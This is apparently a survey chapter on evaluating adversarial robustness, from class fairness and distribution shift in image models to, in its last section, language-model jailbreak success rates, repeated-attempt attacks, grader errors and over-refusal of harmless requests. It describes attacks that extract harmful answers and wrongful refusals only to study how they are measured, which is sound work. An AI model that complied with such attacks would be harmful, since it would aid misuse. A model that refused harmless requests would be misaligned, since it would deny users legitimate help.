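A gap can close because the weakest class improves or because the others get worse. If only the others get worse, nobody benefits, which philosophers and lawyers call "levelling down". The table separates the two effects. On ResNet-18, worst-class training narrows the gap between the worst class and the mean of the other nine from 29.9 to 17.7 points. The worst class gains 8.4 points, about 69% of the change, and the other nine lose 3.8 points on average. On WideResNet-34-10, the worst class's gain accounts for 74% of the change. With cost-sensitive learning, that gain accounts for only 43% and 46% on the two networks, so more than half of the narrowing comes from losses in the other classes.

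These shares compare one class with an average over nine, so they understate the number of images lost. Cats are the weakest class with TRADES on ResNet-18. With worst-class training, every class has at least 30.1% robust accuracy, so the model is robust on at least 84 more cats. But it is robust on 260 fewer images overall, so the other nine classes together lose at least 344. Deer also gained, so the remaining eight classes lost even more. If the gain on cats is exactly 84, worst-class training reduces the total harm only if an error on a cat is more than about four times as harmful as an error on another class.

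Some of these losses may be hard to avoid when two classes resemble each other. In Tian and colleagues' experiment, making cats more robust made dogs less robust. DAFA deliberately makes such trades between similar classes. But narrowing the gap does not always lower average accuracy. Compared with PGD adversarial training on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, FRL with both tools raised worst-class robust accuracy from 26.3% to 36.0% and average robust accuracy from 53.6% to 56.1%. Average and worst-class clean accuracy also improved.

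Judging methods only by how equal their class accuracies are can favour a less accurate method. Li and Liu compare methods by the variance of class accuracies under the Carlini-Wagner attack. Cost-sensitive learning has by far the lowest variance, 0.0027 against 0.0147 for worst-class training. But worst-class training has higher average accuracy (47.57% against 41.60%) and higher worst-class accuracy (33.3% against 31.3%).

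Shah and colleagues propose a combined score, the mean over classes minus half the range, which has the same weakness. If the best of ten classes gets worse by 0.1 and the others stay the same, the mean falls by 0.01 and the range by 0.1, so the combined score rises by 0.04. In one model by Augustin and colleagues, cars score 0.652 and the next-best class, trucks, 0.588. Lowering the score for cars to 0.588 would help no class, but it would move the model from fifth to fourth place among the 17 models.

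Li and Liu's own measure adds the relative change in worst-class accuracy to the relative change in average accuracy. It avoids this problem because making the best class worse always lowers it. However, when worst-class accuracy starts close to zero, a tiny gain in it dominates the sum. On CIFAR-100, FRL with reweighting raised worst-class accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack from 1% to 2%, which is one more correctly classified image. Average accuracy fell from 24.87% to 22.39%, a net loss of 248 correctly classified images. The measure is still $1-0.10=0.90$, far above the 0.33 for worst-class training on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. Reporting worst-class and average accuracy side by side avoids both problems.

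### Parity between groups of people

Levelling down matters more when the groups are people. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (Rivas and Frank, 2026) studies 45,222 records from Adult Income, a dataset for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Its fairness goal is demographic parity, which means that the model predicts a high income for the same share of men and women. Unlike equal robust accuracy, demographic parity ignores whether the predictions are correct. A model that makes no errors even under attack still violates parity if a larger share of men than women in the data have high incomes.

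The method adds a penalty to adversarial training whenever the squared difference between the mean predicted probabilities for men and women exceeds a budget. The model doesn't receive a person's sex as an input. The attacker may change six numerical fields, such as age and working hours. The table shows results for a middle value of the budget. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the accuracy on people with high incomes and the accuracy on people with low incomes. The parity gap is the share of positive predictions among men minus the share among women.

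| Model | Training | Balanced accuracy, attacked | Parity gap, clean | Parity gap, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Ordinary | 64.1% | 19.0 points | 23.9 points |
| | Adversarial | 71.9% | 18.5 points | 19.2 points |
| | Adversarial, with budget | 67.3% | 9.1 points | 9.2 points |
| Small neural network | Ordinary | 62.8% | 18.6 points | 24.2 points |
| | Adversarial | 74.2% | 18.3 points | 18.9 points |
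| | Adversarial, with budget | 71.1% | 10.0 points | 9.6 points |

Adversarial training prevents most of the growth in the parity gap under attack but hardly changes the gap without attack. The budget cuts the gap by about half and lowers balanced accuracy under attack by 3 to 5 points.

Most of the reduction in the gap comes from fewer positive predictions for men. On clean data with logistic regression, the share of men with a positive prediction falls by 8.4 points, while the share of women rises by 1.0. For the neural network, the share falls by 6.4 points for men and rises by 1.8 for women. The increase for women therefore accounts for about 10% of the reduction with logistic regression and 22% with the neural network.

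The effect on people who actually have high incomes is more striking. With logistic regression, the budget lowers the share of high-earning men that the model correctly identifies by 15.8 points and raises the share of high-earning women by 4.5 points. The gap between them changes from 17.3 points in favour of men to 3.0 points in favour of women, though the final gap varies by more than 3.0 points between the three random splits of the data. With the neural network, the gap changes from 8.7 points in favour of men to 8.7 in favour of women. Under attack, with the tightest budget, it is about 20 points in favour of women in both models.

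Rivas and Frank prove that demographic parity puts no limit on this difference. Suppose half of the men and half of the women have high incomes. A model that gives a positive prediction to exactly the high-earning men and the low-earning women satisfies parity perfectly, but it identifies every high-earning man and no high-earning woman.

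## Does robustness on one dataset carry over to another?

Results for single inputs and classes depend on the test set. Researchers who ask whether robustness carries over to another dataset may mean any of three comparisons, each of which changes something different.

| Comparison | Trained parameters | Classes | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining a method on another dataset | New | New | Whether the training method works elsewhere |
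| Testing a finished model on shifted data | Unchanged | Unchanged | Whether this model stays robust when the images change |
| Using a pretrained model for many tasks | Unchanged or fine-tuned | New | Whether earlier training helps with new tasks |

### Retraining a method

For *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), Wang, Pang and colleagues trained one WideResNet-70-16 on CIFAR-10 and another on CIFAR-100, each with 50 million additional synthetic images. RobustBench lists both at $\varepsilon=8/255$. The table compares them with two other methods that RobustBench lists for both datasets. Rebuffi and colleagues also trained a WideResNet-70-16, but with one million synthetic images. XCiT-L12, by Debenedetti and colleagues, is a transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and learns how they relate. "Share kept" is robust accuracy divided by clean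 accuracy, which is the share of correctly classified images that the model still classifies correctly under attack.

| Model | CIFAR-10: clean | Robust | Share kept | CIFAR-100: clean | Robust | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Pang's WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% | 75.8% | 75.22% | 42.66% | 56.7% |
| Rebuffi's WideResNet-70-16 | 88.54% | 64.20% | 72.5% | 63.56% | 34.64% | 54.5% |
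| XCiT-L12 | 91.73% | 57.58% | 62.8% | 70.76% | 35.08% | 49.6% |

Wang and Pang's method has 28 points lower robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. If the CIFAR-100 model had kept the same share of its correct predictions under attack as the CIFAR-10 model, its robust accuracy would be 57.0%. By this calculation, about half of the difference is due to lower clean accuracy, and the rest is because the correct predictions are more vulnerable to attack.

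Harder pictures are only one possible reason for the 28-point difference. CIFAR-100 also gives an attacker 99 wrong labels to aim at instead of nine, and many of its classes are similar. Five are kinds of tree, so an attack that changes the prediction from oak to maple succeeds, although it would fail if both had the label "tree". CIFAR-100 has only 500 original training images per class, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10. The two models also share a design but none of their trained parameters, so the difference does not measure what happens to any one model when its data change.

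ImageNet results are also hard to compare with those on the CIFAR datasets, because the attack limits and the models differ. In the results that Croce and colleagues publish with the RobustBench software, the best ImageNet model has 59.68% robust accuracy, 17 points above the best CIFAR-100 model, even though ImageNet has ten times as many classes. But the attacker may change each ImageNet pixel value by at most 4/255, half the limit for the CIFAR datasets. In Balaji and colleagues' experiments, doubling the limit from 4/255 to 8/255 lowered the robust accuracy of the ImageNet model trained with adaptive limits by about seven points. The leading ImageNet models also have different architectures and work with larger images, and Wang and Pang's method has no ImageNet entry.

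Thirty methods appear with the same architecture in both the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 rankings. The rank correlation between their robust accuracies on the two datasets, calculated from the published figures, is 0.87, so a method that does well on CIFAR-10 usually does well on CIFAR-100 too. The three XCiT models are the clearest exception. Among the 30, they rank 14th, 16th and 24th on CIFAR-10 but 7th, 9th and 11th on CIFAR-100.

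XCiT-L12 trails Rebuffi's model in robust accuracy by 6.62 points on CIFAR-10 but leads it by 0.44 points, or 44 images, on CIFAR-100. The lead comes from XCiT-L12's clean accuracy, which is 7.2 points higher. A larger share of the correct predictions from Rebuffi's model still stay correct under attack. The XCiT models share both an architecture and a training recipe, so the rankings can't show which of the two helped on CIFAR-100.

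Comparing a model with and without one component is more informative, because the dataset affects both versions. The MeanSparse operator lowered the best known robust accuracy of its base models on both CIFAR datasets, and it does no better on ImageNet. The networks Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L reach 58.92% and 58.22% with the operator, while published versions without it reach 59.56% and 58.48%.

### Testing the same model on shifted data

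A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is tested on. In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) conducted the largest study of how such shifts affect adversarial robustness. They evaluated 706 models, 519 of which they trained themselves, under 23 shifts. They also tested the models against six unseen attack types, which the section on single inputs covers.

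Fifteen of the 23 shifts are artificial corruptions, such as blur, fog and noise, each at five levels of severity. The other eight are new collections of images, four for CIFAR-10 models and four for ImageNet models. The four for CIFAR-10 are:

- CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2, two attempts to rebuild the test set with new images from the original source.
- CINIC, which contains ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes, reduced to the size of CIFAR-10 images.
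- CIFAR10-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other artistic versions of the objects.

The attack changes images that have already been shifted. For example, it can change each pixel value in a picture of a frog in fog by up to 8/255, the same limit as in training. AutoAttack would have been too slow for 80 evaluations per model, so Li, Wang and colleagues used a faster attack called MM5. On shifted images, MM5's estimates for ten models were 0.1 to 0.4 points higher than AutoAttack's, too little to affect the main results.

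On average, the shifts lowered robust accuracy by 18 points for CIFAR-10 models trained against $\ell_\infty$ changes, 20 points for those trained against $\ell_2$ changes and 27 points for ImageNet models. The next table shows five of the CIFAR-10 models trained against $\ell_\infty$ changes.

| Model | Robust accuracy, original data | Robust accuracy, shifted data | Points lost | Share retained |
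|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Pang's WideResNet-70-16 | 70.7% | 44.4% | 26.3 | 63% |
| Helper-based adversarial training (Rade) | 60.9% | 35.1% | 25.8 | 58% |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 60.1% | 38.2% | 21.9 | 64% |
| TRADES | 52.6% | 31.6% | 21.0 | 60% |
| Fast adversarial training | 43.3% | 25.3% | 18.0 | 58% |

Li, Wang and colleagues observe that more robust models lose more points and conclude that progress on the original data brings diminishing returns under shift. The observation is right when losses are counted in points. In this table, the strongest model loses the most points but retains a larger share of its robustness than the weakest. The slope between those two models is 0.70, so each point gained on the original data comes with about 0.7 points on shifted data. As long as the slope stays the same, the gains on shifted data are smaller than those on the original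 data but do not diminish.

### How well the original ranking predicts the new one

For each shift, Li, Wang and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts robust accuracy on the shifted data from robust accuracy on the original data. For most shifts, the line accounted for more than 90% of the variation between models ($R^2 > 0.9$). Earlier research had found such lines for clean accuracy, but clean and robust accuracy often conflict, so robust accuracy might not have followed the same pattern. RobustBench's developers had also seen the pattern, but only for 39 models and three shifts.

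Clean accuracy on the original data is a poor predictor of robust accuracy on shifted data. The two had no evident relation on CIFAR-10 and only a weak one on ImageNet.

Even a high $R^2$ is also of limited use for choosing between two similar models. If robust accuracy on the shifted data has a standard deviation of 8 points across all models and $R^2$ is 0.9, the typical prediction error is $8\sqrt{0.1}\approx2.5$ points. If the line predicts a one-point lead for one model over another, and the errors are normal and independent, the predicted order is wrong about 39% of the time. The published results are consistent with this. The models ranked third to seventh on the original data have robust accuracies from 67.7% to 66.0%. On shifted data, all five lie between 42.3% and 42.7%, and the model originally ranked sixth is the best of them.

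The range of models also affects $R^2$. A collection that includes very weak models will produce a clear line even if the strong ones are in no particular order. Li, Wang and colleagues excluded models whose clean and robust accuracies added up to less than 110%, which left 557. The line fitted less well for CIFAR10-R, ImageNet-A (photographs chosen because ordinary networks misclassify them), noise, fog and contrast. Excluding more of the weaker models made the fit for these shifts even worse, so the departures from the line are mostly among strong models, where the choice of model matters most.

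Noise caused the worst failure. Rade's helper-based model lost 46 points under Gaussian noise, while the average model lost 9. Under two other kinds of noise, it lost 43 and 38 points, compared with averages of 12 and 8. Each corruption has a weight of one thirtieth in the benchmark's overall score for shifted data, so with average losses under the three kinds of noise, the model would have scored about 3.3 points higher, at 38.4%. That is almost the same as the score for the model trained with adversarial weight perturbation, which was slightly less robust on the original data. Noise alone can therefore explain why the helper-based model falls so far behind it.

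Adversarially trained models can be less accurate than an ordinary model in fog, even without an attack. In a demonstration by Croce and colleagues on 1,000 images with the heaviest fog, an ordinary model classified 74.4% correctly, while three adversarially trained models, by Engstrom, Carmon and Rice, reached 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. Of these three, Engstrom's model is the most accurate in fog but has the lowest robust accuracy on the original CIFAR-10. Averaged over all kinds of corruption, however, adversarial training improves accuracy.

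Part of the drop on CIFAR10-R comes from its lack of airplanes and horses, which are among the more robust classes. In the small network that Xu and colleagues measured class by class, leaving out those two classes would lower average robust accuracy from 44.7% to 42.4%. The average drop on CIFAR10-R was 38 points, so the change of style must account for most of it.

Evaluators often have no labels for the data on which they plan to use a model. In 2022, Baek and colleagues showed how to predict clean accuracy on such data from the agreement between models. For every pair of models, the evaluator measures how often both give the same answer on the original data and on the new data. Li, Wang and colleagues did this with attacked images and again found a nearly linear relation between the two rates, with an $R^2$ of 0.99 for CIFAR-10.1 and 0.95 for one kind of noise. This suggests that the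 method would work for robust accuracy, provided that robustness follows the same line as agreement.

The straight-line relation does not hold for all datasets. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reports that on some datasets, models that do better in-distribution (on data like the training data) do worse out of distribution.

### Beating the line

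If the lines continue to hold, they limit what current methods can achieve. Li, Wang and colleagues extended each line to a hypothetical model with 100% robust accuracy on the original data. Its predicted robust accuracy under shift was 66% for CIFAR-10 with $\ell_\infty$ changes, 71% for CIFAR-10 with $\ell_2$ changes and 43% for ImageNet. For ImageNet pictures in fog, the slope was only about 0.1, so a gain of ten points on the original data would bring a gain of about one point in fog.

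These figures are extrapolated beyond any existing model. On CIFAR-10, the strongest models in the study had about 71% robust accuracy against $\ell_\infty$ changes and 85% against $\ell_2$ changes. The current RobustBench leader for $\ell_\infty$ changes, a later model, is only three points higher. A trend fitted to such models may not stay linear all the way to 100%, and for $\ell_\infty$ changes, the invalid images that Bartoldson and colleagues found make 100% an unreasonable target. The fitted lines are better evidence about the next few points of progress than about the final limit.

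A model that lies above the line has "effective robustness", which means that it does better on shifted data than its results on the original data predict:

$$\text{effective robustness}=R_{\text{shifted}}-\big(\text{slope}\times R_{\text{original}}+\text{intercept}\big).$$

Few methods make a network much more robust on shifted data than its robustness on the original data predicts. One of the best is variation regularization, which trains the network to respond similarly to different perturbed versions of an image. A ResNet-18 trained this way had 48.9% robust accuracy on the original data and 31.4% on shifted data, 1.7 points higher than predicted. A comparable network with ordinary PGD training had 49.4% and 30.2%. Variation regularization therefore gave 1.2 points more robust accuracy on shifted data, but 10.5 points less clean accuracy.

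Effective robustness does not measure the absolute level of robustness. Another network, trained with the same regularization and attacks limited by perceptual similarity, was also 1.7 points above the line, but its robust accuracy on shifted data was 17.4%. High accuracy on shifted images without an attack does not imply high robust accuracy either. CARD-Deck, a leading method against corruptions, classified 83.5% of the shifted images correctly without an attack and 0.5% with one.

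Adversarial training does help with one natural change. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested ImageNet models on short runs of neighbouring video frames, where a model had to classify every frame correctly. Adversarially trained models were on average 6.7 and 4.9 points above the line on the two video datasets. They may have done well because the test resembles an attack, in that the worst frame decides the result.

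### Small changes in severity

A benchmark that averages over weak and strong levels of a corruption such as noise may miss changes in how models rank from one level to another. Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) studied this without attacks in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*. They made ten noisy versions of the MNIST digits, with the standard deviation of the noise rising in steps of 0.08 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. They trained small networks on the clean digits and the least noisy version, using ordinary training and more than 20 methods designed for shifted data. For each method, they then selected the three of 20 models that did best at noise level 4.

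| Training method | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAD | 94.1% | 78.7% | 58.6% |
| Mixup | 93.2% | 84.1% | 69.2% |
| VREx | 90.1% | 74.3% | 53.4% |
| Ordinary training | 77.8% | 47.7% | 26.5% |

CAD leads Mixup by 0.9 points at level 4 but trails it by 5.4 points at level 5 and by 10.6 points at level 6. Someone who tested only up to level 4 would choose the wrong method for slightly noisier images. A much larger network, ResNet-50, reduced the losses for some methods but also changed the methods' ranking. Mixup fell from 85.4% at level 4 to 49.2% at level 5, while ordinary training fell from 97.4% to 84.0%.

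Li, Hong and colleagues attribute the sudden losses to the features a network uses. Images of the networks' attention suggest that the ordinarily trained network relied on small local details of the digits, which heavy noise destroys, while the CAD network relied more on overall shape. Both kinds of feature work equally well on clean digits, so a test on clean data can't distinguish the two networks.

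These accuracies were measured without attack on a very simple dataset, although the researchers saw a similar pattern on darkened, noisy CIFAR-10 images. The same methods may not swap ranks under attack. But the ranking here depends on the strength of the noise, just as it depends on $\varepsilon$ when robustness curves cross, as described in the section on single inputs. OODRobustBench averages robust accuracy over all five levels of each corruption, so its overall score can't show the level at which two models swap ranks.

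### Pretrained models on many tasks

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, can classify images from a dataset it has never been trained on. It has one network for images and another for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. To classify an image, CLIP compares the image's embedding with the embeddings of phrases such as "a photo of a cat" and chooses the closest. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no training examples for the new task.

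CLIP was not trained to withstand attacks. In 2022, Mao and colleagues proposed TeCoA, which fine-tunes the image network on attacked ImageNet pictures so that their embeddings stay close to the text of the correct label. FARE, which Schlarmann and colleagues introduced in 2024, does not use labels. Let $\phi_0$ be the original image network and $\phi$ the one being trained. FARE minimizes

$$\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\big\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi_0(x)\big\|_2^2.$$

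FARE aims to keep the embedding of an attacked picture close to the one that the original CLIP gives the clean picture. This is meant to preserve CLIP's abilities on other tasks, whereas training with TeCoA's labels fits the network more closely to the thousand classes of ImageNet.

Both methods adversarially fine-tune the network on ImageNet's images and classes, so only the zero-shot results on other datasets show whether robustness carries over to new tasks. An average that includes ImageNet mixes robustness on the fine-tuning task with robustness on new ones. Zero-shot robust accuracy also depends on the list of phrases. Adding the names of similar classes to the list gives the attacker more wrong answers to target, even though the network and the images stay the same.

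Pretraining on a very large dataset does not guarantee stable results on a new task either. Li, Hong and colleagues found that CLIP models adapted to new tasks could reach nearly perfect accuracy on data like the adaptation data. But a mild shift of a kind rare in CLIP's original training data could lower their accuracy more than that of models trained from scratch. Training the CLIP models further on data with this shift improved their robustness in general. These tests did not involve attacks.

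### What fine-tuning does to robustness

Most users adapt a pretrained model by fine-tuning it on their own data, usually without adversarial training. Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, tracked robustness during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned 231 models with seven methods, starting from ViT-Base, an ordinary transformer pretrained on 14 million ImageNet images. They attacked models on five datasets, using PGD with 15 steps and a limit of only 1/255. At 8/255, such models would probably have almost no robust accuracy to compare.

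On Caltech-256, a dataset of images of everyday objects, four of the methods reached about 90% clean accuracy within 1,000 training steps. Robust accuracy rose to about 25% around step 400 and fell to about 10% by the end of training. The early rise is expected because a model has to classify images correctly before it can do so robustly. The later fall resembles robust overfitting, since robust accuracy on the test images fell while clean accuracy did not, although this training used no attacks. A developer who tracked only clean accuracy would keep training and lose more than half of the robust accuracy.

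To compare the methods, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues recorded clean and robust accuracy at many points during training. A point belongs to a method's Pareto frontier if no other point is at least as good on both measures and better on one. The larger the area under this frontier, the better the compromises that the method offers. The best method depended on the dataset:

- On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, methods that change only peripheral parts of the network did best. BitFit, which trains only the bias terms (constants added within each layer), had an area more than 75% above the average of all methods.
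- On Caltech-256, the best results came from Compacter, which adds small trainable modules around the network's attention layers. Its area was 57.5% above average.
- On CUB-200, which has 200 species of birds, Compacter was again ahead, by 34.6%.

These percentages are relative to an average that differs between datasets, so BitFit's advantage on CIFAR-10 is not necessarily larger in points than Compacter's on CUB-200. Testing with PGD alone may also overestimate robustness, perhaps by more for some methods than for others.

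On a sixth dataset, DomainNet, they fine-tuned models on one style of image, such as photographs, and tested them without an attack on other styles, such as sketches. Accuracy on the other styles followed ordinary accuracy and did not decline late in training. Stable accuracy across styles therefore does not show that fine-tuning has preserved robustness to attacks.

They also offer a theoretical reason why full fine-tuning should hurt. In their linear model, a classifier adds up $d$ weak features, and fine-tuning changes $k$ of the weights. They calculate that for 99% accuracy, each feature needs an average strength of at least

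$$\eta\ge\frac{2.33}{\sqrt{k+d}},$$

so changing more weights lets the model rely on weaker features, which an attacker can reverse more easily. The calculation treats the second contribution of each changed feature as new, independent evidence. In their example, full fine-tuning doubles every weight, which doubles the classifier's score but never changes its sign. The predictions stay the same, and the required strength remains $2.33/\sqrt d$. The argument therefore does not explain the experiments, although the measured decline in robustness does not depend on it.

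### How averaging decides the winner

If the best method changes from dataset to dataset, an overall ranking depends on how the evaluator combines the results. Suppose two models have these robust accuracies on three datasets.

| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Mean | Geometric mean | Worst dataset | Datasets won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 30% | 20% | 36.7% | 33.0% | 20% | 1 |
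| Model B | 45% | 35% | 27% | 35.7% | 34.9% | 27% | 2 |

Model A has the higher mean because it leads by 15 points on dataset 1 and trails by only 5 and 7 points on the other two. Model B wins on two of the three datasets, and its lowest score is higher than Model A's. It also has the higher geometric mean (the cube root of the product of the three scores), which reflects relative rather than absolute improvements.

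Using the ordinary mean still leaves the choice of weights open. When datasets 2 and 3 have equal weight, model A leads only if dataset 1 has more than two sevenths (about 29%) of the total weight. With equal weights for all three, dataset 1 has 33%. Adding a fourth dataset very similar to dataset 2, on which model A scores 30% and model B 35%, changes the means to 35.0% for model A and 35.5% for model B. Pooling all test images instead of averaging the datasets gives the largest dataset the most influence. Model A leads by 50% to 41% if dataset 1 has 10,000 images and datasets 2 and 3 have 2,000 each, but model B leads by 32% to 28% if dataset 1 has 2,000 and datasets 2 and 3 have 10,000 each.

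Some benchmarks divide each score by a reference score, as MultiRobustBench does for attacks, so that hard datasets count as much as easy ones. If the reference scores are those of the best known models, at 75%, 40% and 30% on the three datasets, model A averages 74% of the reference and model B 79%.

Average ranks avoid differences in scale but depend on which other models are included. When only A and B are compared, B has the better average rank, 1.33 against 1.67. If two more models are added that rank between A and B on dataset 1 and below both elsewhere, B's average rank becomes 2.00 while A's stays at 1.67. Model A now ranks first, although neither A nor B has changed.

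OODRobustBench shows how much such choices matter. Its score for shifted data is the mean of two averages, one over the four new image collections and one over the 75 combinations of corruption and severity. CIFAR10-R, one of the four collections, therefore has a weight of one eighth, nearly four times the combined weight of fog at all severity levels. CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2, two reconstructions of the same test set, together have a quarter of the weight.

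The final ranking averages this score with robust accuracy against unseen attacks. A model trained with hypersphere embedding, which normalizes the network's features and weights, ranks 70th on the original data but third overall. Its robust accuracy on shifted data is 32.4%, only 0.8 points above TRADES, which ranks 99th. It ranks so high because its robust accuracy against unseen attacks is 46.2%, compared with 26.5% for TRADES. That figure may be too high, since ordinary PGD greatly overestimated this defence's robustness in Tian and colleagues' tests.

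Wang and Pang's WideResNet-70-16 has the best score on shifted data but ranks second overall. Adaptive smoothing, a mixture of an accurate network and a robust one, ranks first. It scores 43.3% on shifted data and 46.7% against unseen attacks, where Wang and Pang's model scores 35.8%. Wang and Pang's model is slightly better for someone who expects unfamiliar images but only the usual kind of attack, because the score on shifted data is the relevant one in that case.

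## How do these levels apply to language models?

A language model produces free text in response to a prompt instead of picking a label from a fixed list. Developers train it to help with ordinary requests and to refuse harmful ones, such as requests for help with fraud. An attacker tries to get a harmful answer anyway. The terms used for image classifiers have rough counterparts for language models.

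| Image classifier | Language model |
|---|---|
| Instance: an image with its correct label | A prompt, with a judgement on whether the model should help |
| Class | A category of harm, such as fraud, or a type of task |
| Dataset | A benchmark, which is a fixed collection of prompts |
| Clean accuracy | Helpfulness on ordinary requests, including few wrongful refusals |
| Robust accuracy | Share of harmful requests that the model refuses under attack |

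The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer, and it corresponds to 100% minus robust accuracy. A wrongful refusal, or over-refusal, is a refusal of a harmless request. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to kill a Python process. The user wants to stop a program, but the question looks like one about killing a snake. Evaluators need both rates, because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of 0% and a wrongful refusal rate of 100%.

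### Where the mapping fails

Evaluators attack an image classifier on the same images they use to measure its clean accuracy. With a language model, they measure wrongful refusals on harmless prompts and attack successes on harmful ones, so helpfulness on harmless prompts puts no upper limit on the share of harmful prompts that the model refuses. A harmful prompt can still be in one of three states: the model refuses it even under attack, refuses it only without an attack, or complies in both cases.

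Text also has no counterpart to ε. For images, limiting the change to each pixel value to 8/255 lets all evaluators test against the same attacker and usually leaves the object recognizable. With text, an attacker can reword a request in many ways, and some rewordings turn it into a different, harmless request. Evaluators can limit the number of attempts, the computing time or the attacker's access to the model, but none of these limits is standard.

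There is often no single correct answer either. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) grades refusal on a five-step scale, from a direct answer to a response that rejects even safe related requests or ends the conversation. The result of a comparison can depend on whether partial refusals count. *UpSafe°C* (2025) tests a safety method on harmless but sensitive-sounding prompts from the OR-Bench benchmark. The model trained with this method fully refused 30.1% of the prompts, compared with 39.9% for a model with ordinary fine-tuning. With partial refusals included, the figures are 39.8% and 40.9%, so the gap shrinks from 9.8 points to 1.1.

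Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal once and a harmful answer the next time. Each prompt therefore has a probability of failure rather than a fixed outcome. Free text can't be checked against a stored label, so an automatic grader, usually another language model, classifies each answer as harmful or not, and it can make mistakes.

### Repeated attempts

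Suppose that a model gives a harmful answer to a certain prompt in 1% of attempts, and that the attempts are independent. The probability of at least one harmful answer in 100 attempts is

$$1-0.99^{100}\approx0.63.$$

A test with one attempt would almost certainly record the prompt as safe, but an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed about 63% of the time.

For a benchmark of $n$ prompts, where $p_i$ is the probability that a single attempt on prompt $i$ succeeds, the expected attack success rate within $K$ attempts is

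$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big(1-(1-p_i)^K\Big).$$

Here are three invented models tested on 100 prompts.

| Probability of failure per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% on every prompt | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| 10% on ten prompts, 0% on the rest | 1% | 6.5% | 10% |
| 100% on one prompt, 0% on the rest | 1% | 1% | 1% |

All three models have the same average failure rate for a single attempt. The first has a small risk of failing on every prompt, while the third has one flaw that its developer could find and fix. For a given average, the failure rate after many attempts is highest when every prompt has the same risk and lowest when a few prompts always fail and the rest never do. An evaluator who knows only the 1% average therefore can't tell whether the rate after 100 attempts is 1%, 63% or something in between.

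The 63% figure assumes that the attempts are independent. If the model runs without randomness, repeating a prompt mostly returns the same answer. An attacker who learns from each refusal may succeed more often than the formula predicts, and a provider that blocks suspicious accounts may stop the attacker long before the hundredth attempt.

### Comparing attack success rates

Differences in the number of attempts are one reason attack success rates from different studies often can't be compared. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat each rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. That probability depends on what counts as a harmful answer, which requests the attacker might make and the conditions of the attack. They say a meaningful comparison requires both "conceptual coherence", meaning that the underlying probabilities are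 worth comparing, and "measurement validity", meaning that each rate is a sound estimate of its probability.

They compare a failure of the first condition to a medical trial that reports two-year survival for one treatment and three-year survival for another. Their main example is a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, who reported success rates of 89% for their own attack and 31% for an older one on the same model. The older attack got one answer per request, while the new one got 392 and succeeded if the answer that a scoring model ranked highest was harmful. With 392 independent attempts, a 1% chance of success per attempt gives a 98% chance of at least one success. We therefore can't tell from these two rates whether the new attack is better.

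Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated part of the experiment on two models from the Llama 2 family, with 100 harmful requests and 49 answers per request at each of 49 settings. About 20% of single attempts succeeded at most settings, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose as the settings made the answers more random. More randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it slightly for others where it had been almost zero. These changes nearly cancelled out in the average success rate for a single attempt, but not in the success rate over 49 attempts.

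Unequal numbers of attempts can also make an attack look better than no attack. Chu and colleagues gave each of 17 attacks about 50 attempts per request, but gave the baseline of plain requests only one. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same plain requests to one of the models 50 times each, with its sampling set to be very random, and got at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 attacks had reached 88% on that model, and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different graders, so the comparison is approximate, but a fair baseline would clearly have been much higher than the published one.

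The second condition fails if a benchmark's "harmful" requests are not harmful. Chu and colleagues' 160 requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the ten requests under "Political Activities", a category with reported success rates above 80% on two OpenAI models. They judged that complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one request, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. Breaking the results down by category would not correct this error, because it would only show a high rate for a category that the prompts do not represent.

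An earlier version of the argument, *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory* (2024), held that attack success rates generally should not be compared across time, settings or systems. The later version allows comparisons that meet both conditions. Chouldechova and colleagues also exempt tests that only look for examples of failure, because one harmful answer is enough to prove that a model can fail on a prompt.

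### Errors by the grader

A grader's mistakes can make two equally safe models look different. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate for single attempts, $t$ is the share of harmful answers that the grader flags and $f$ is the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake, the expected measured rate is

$$t\,\alpha+f\,(1-\alpha).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which the true rate is 50% for both models and the grader is 80% accurate on both. The values of $t$ and $f$ below follow from their other figures.

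| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True attack success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Harmful answers flagged ($t$) | 76% | 90% |
| Harmless answers flagged ($f$) | 16% | 30% |
| Grader's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Measured attack success rate | 46% | 60% |

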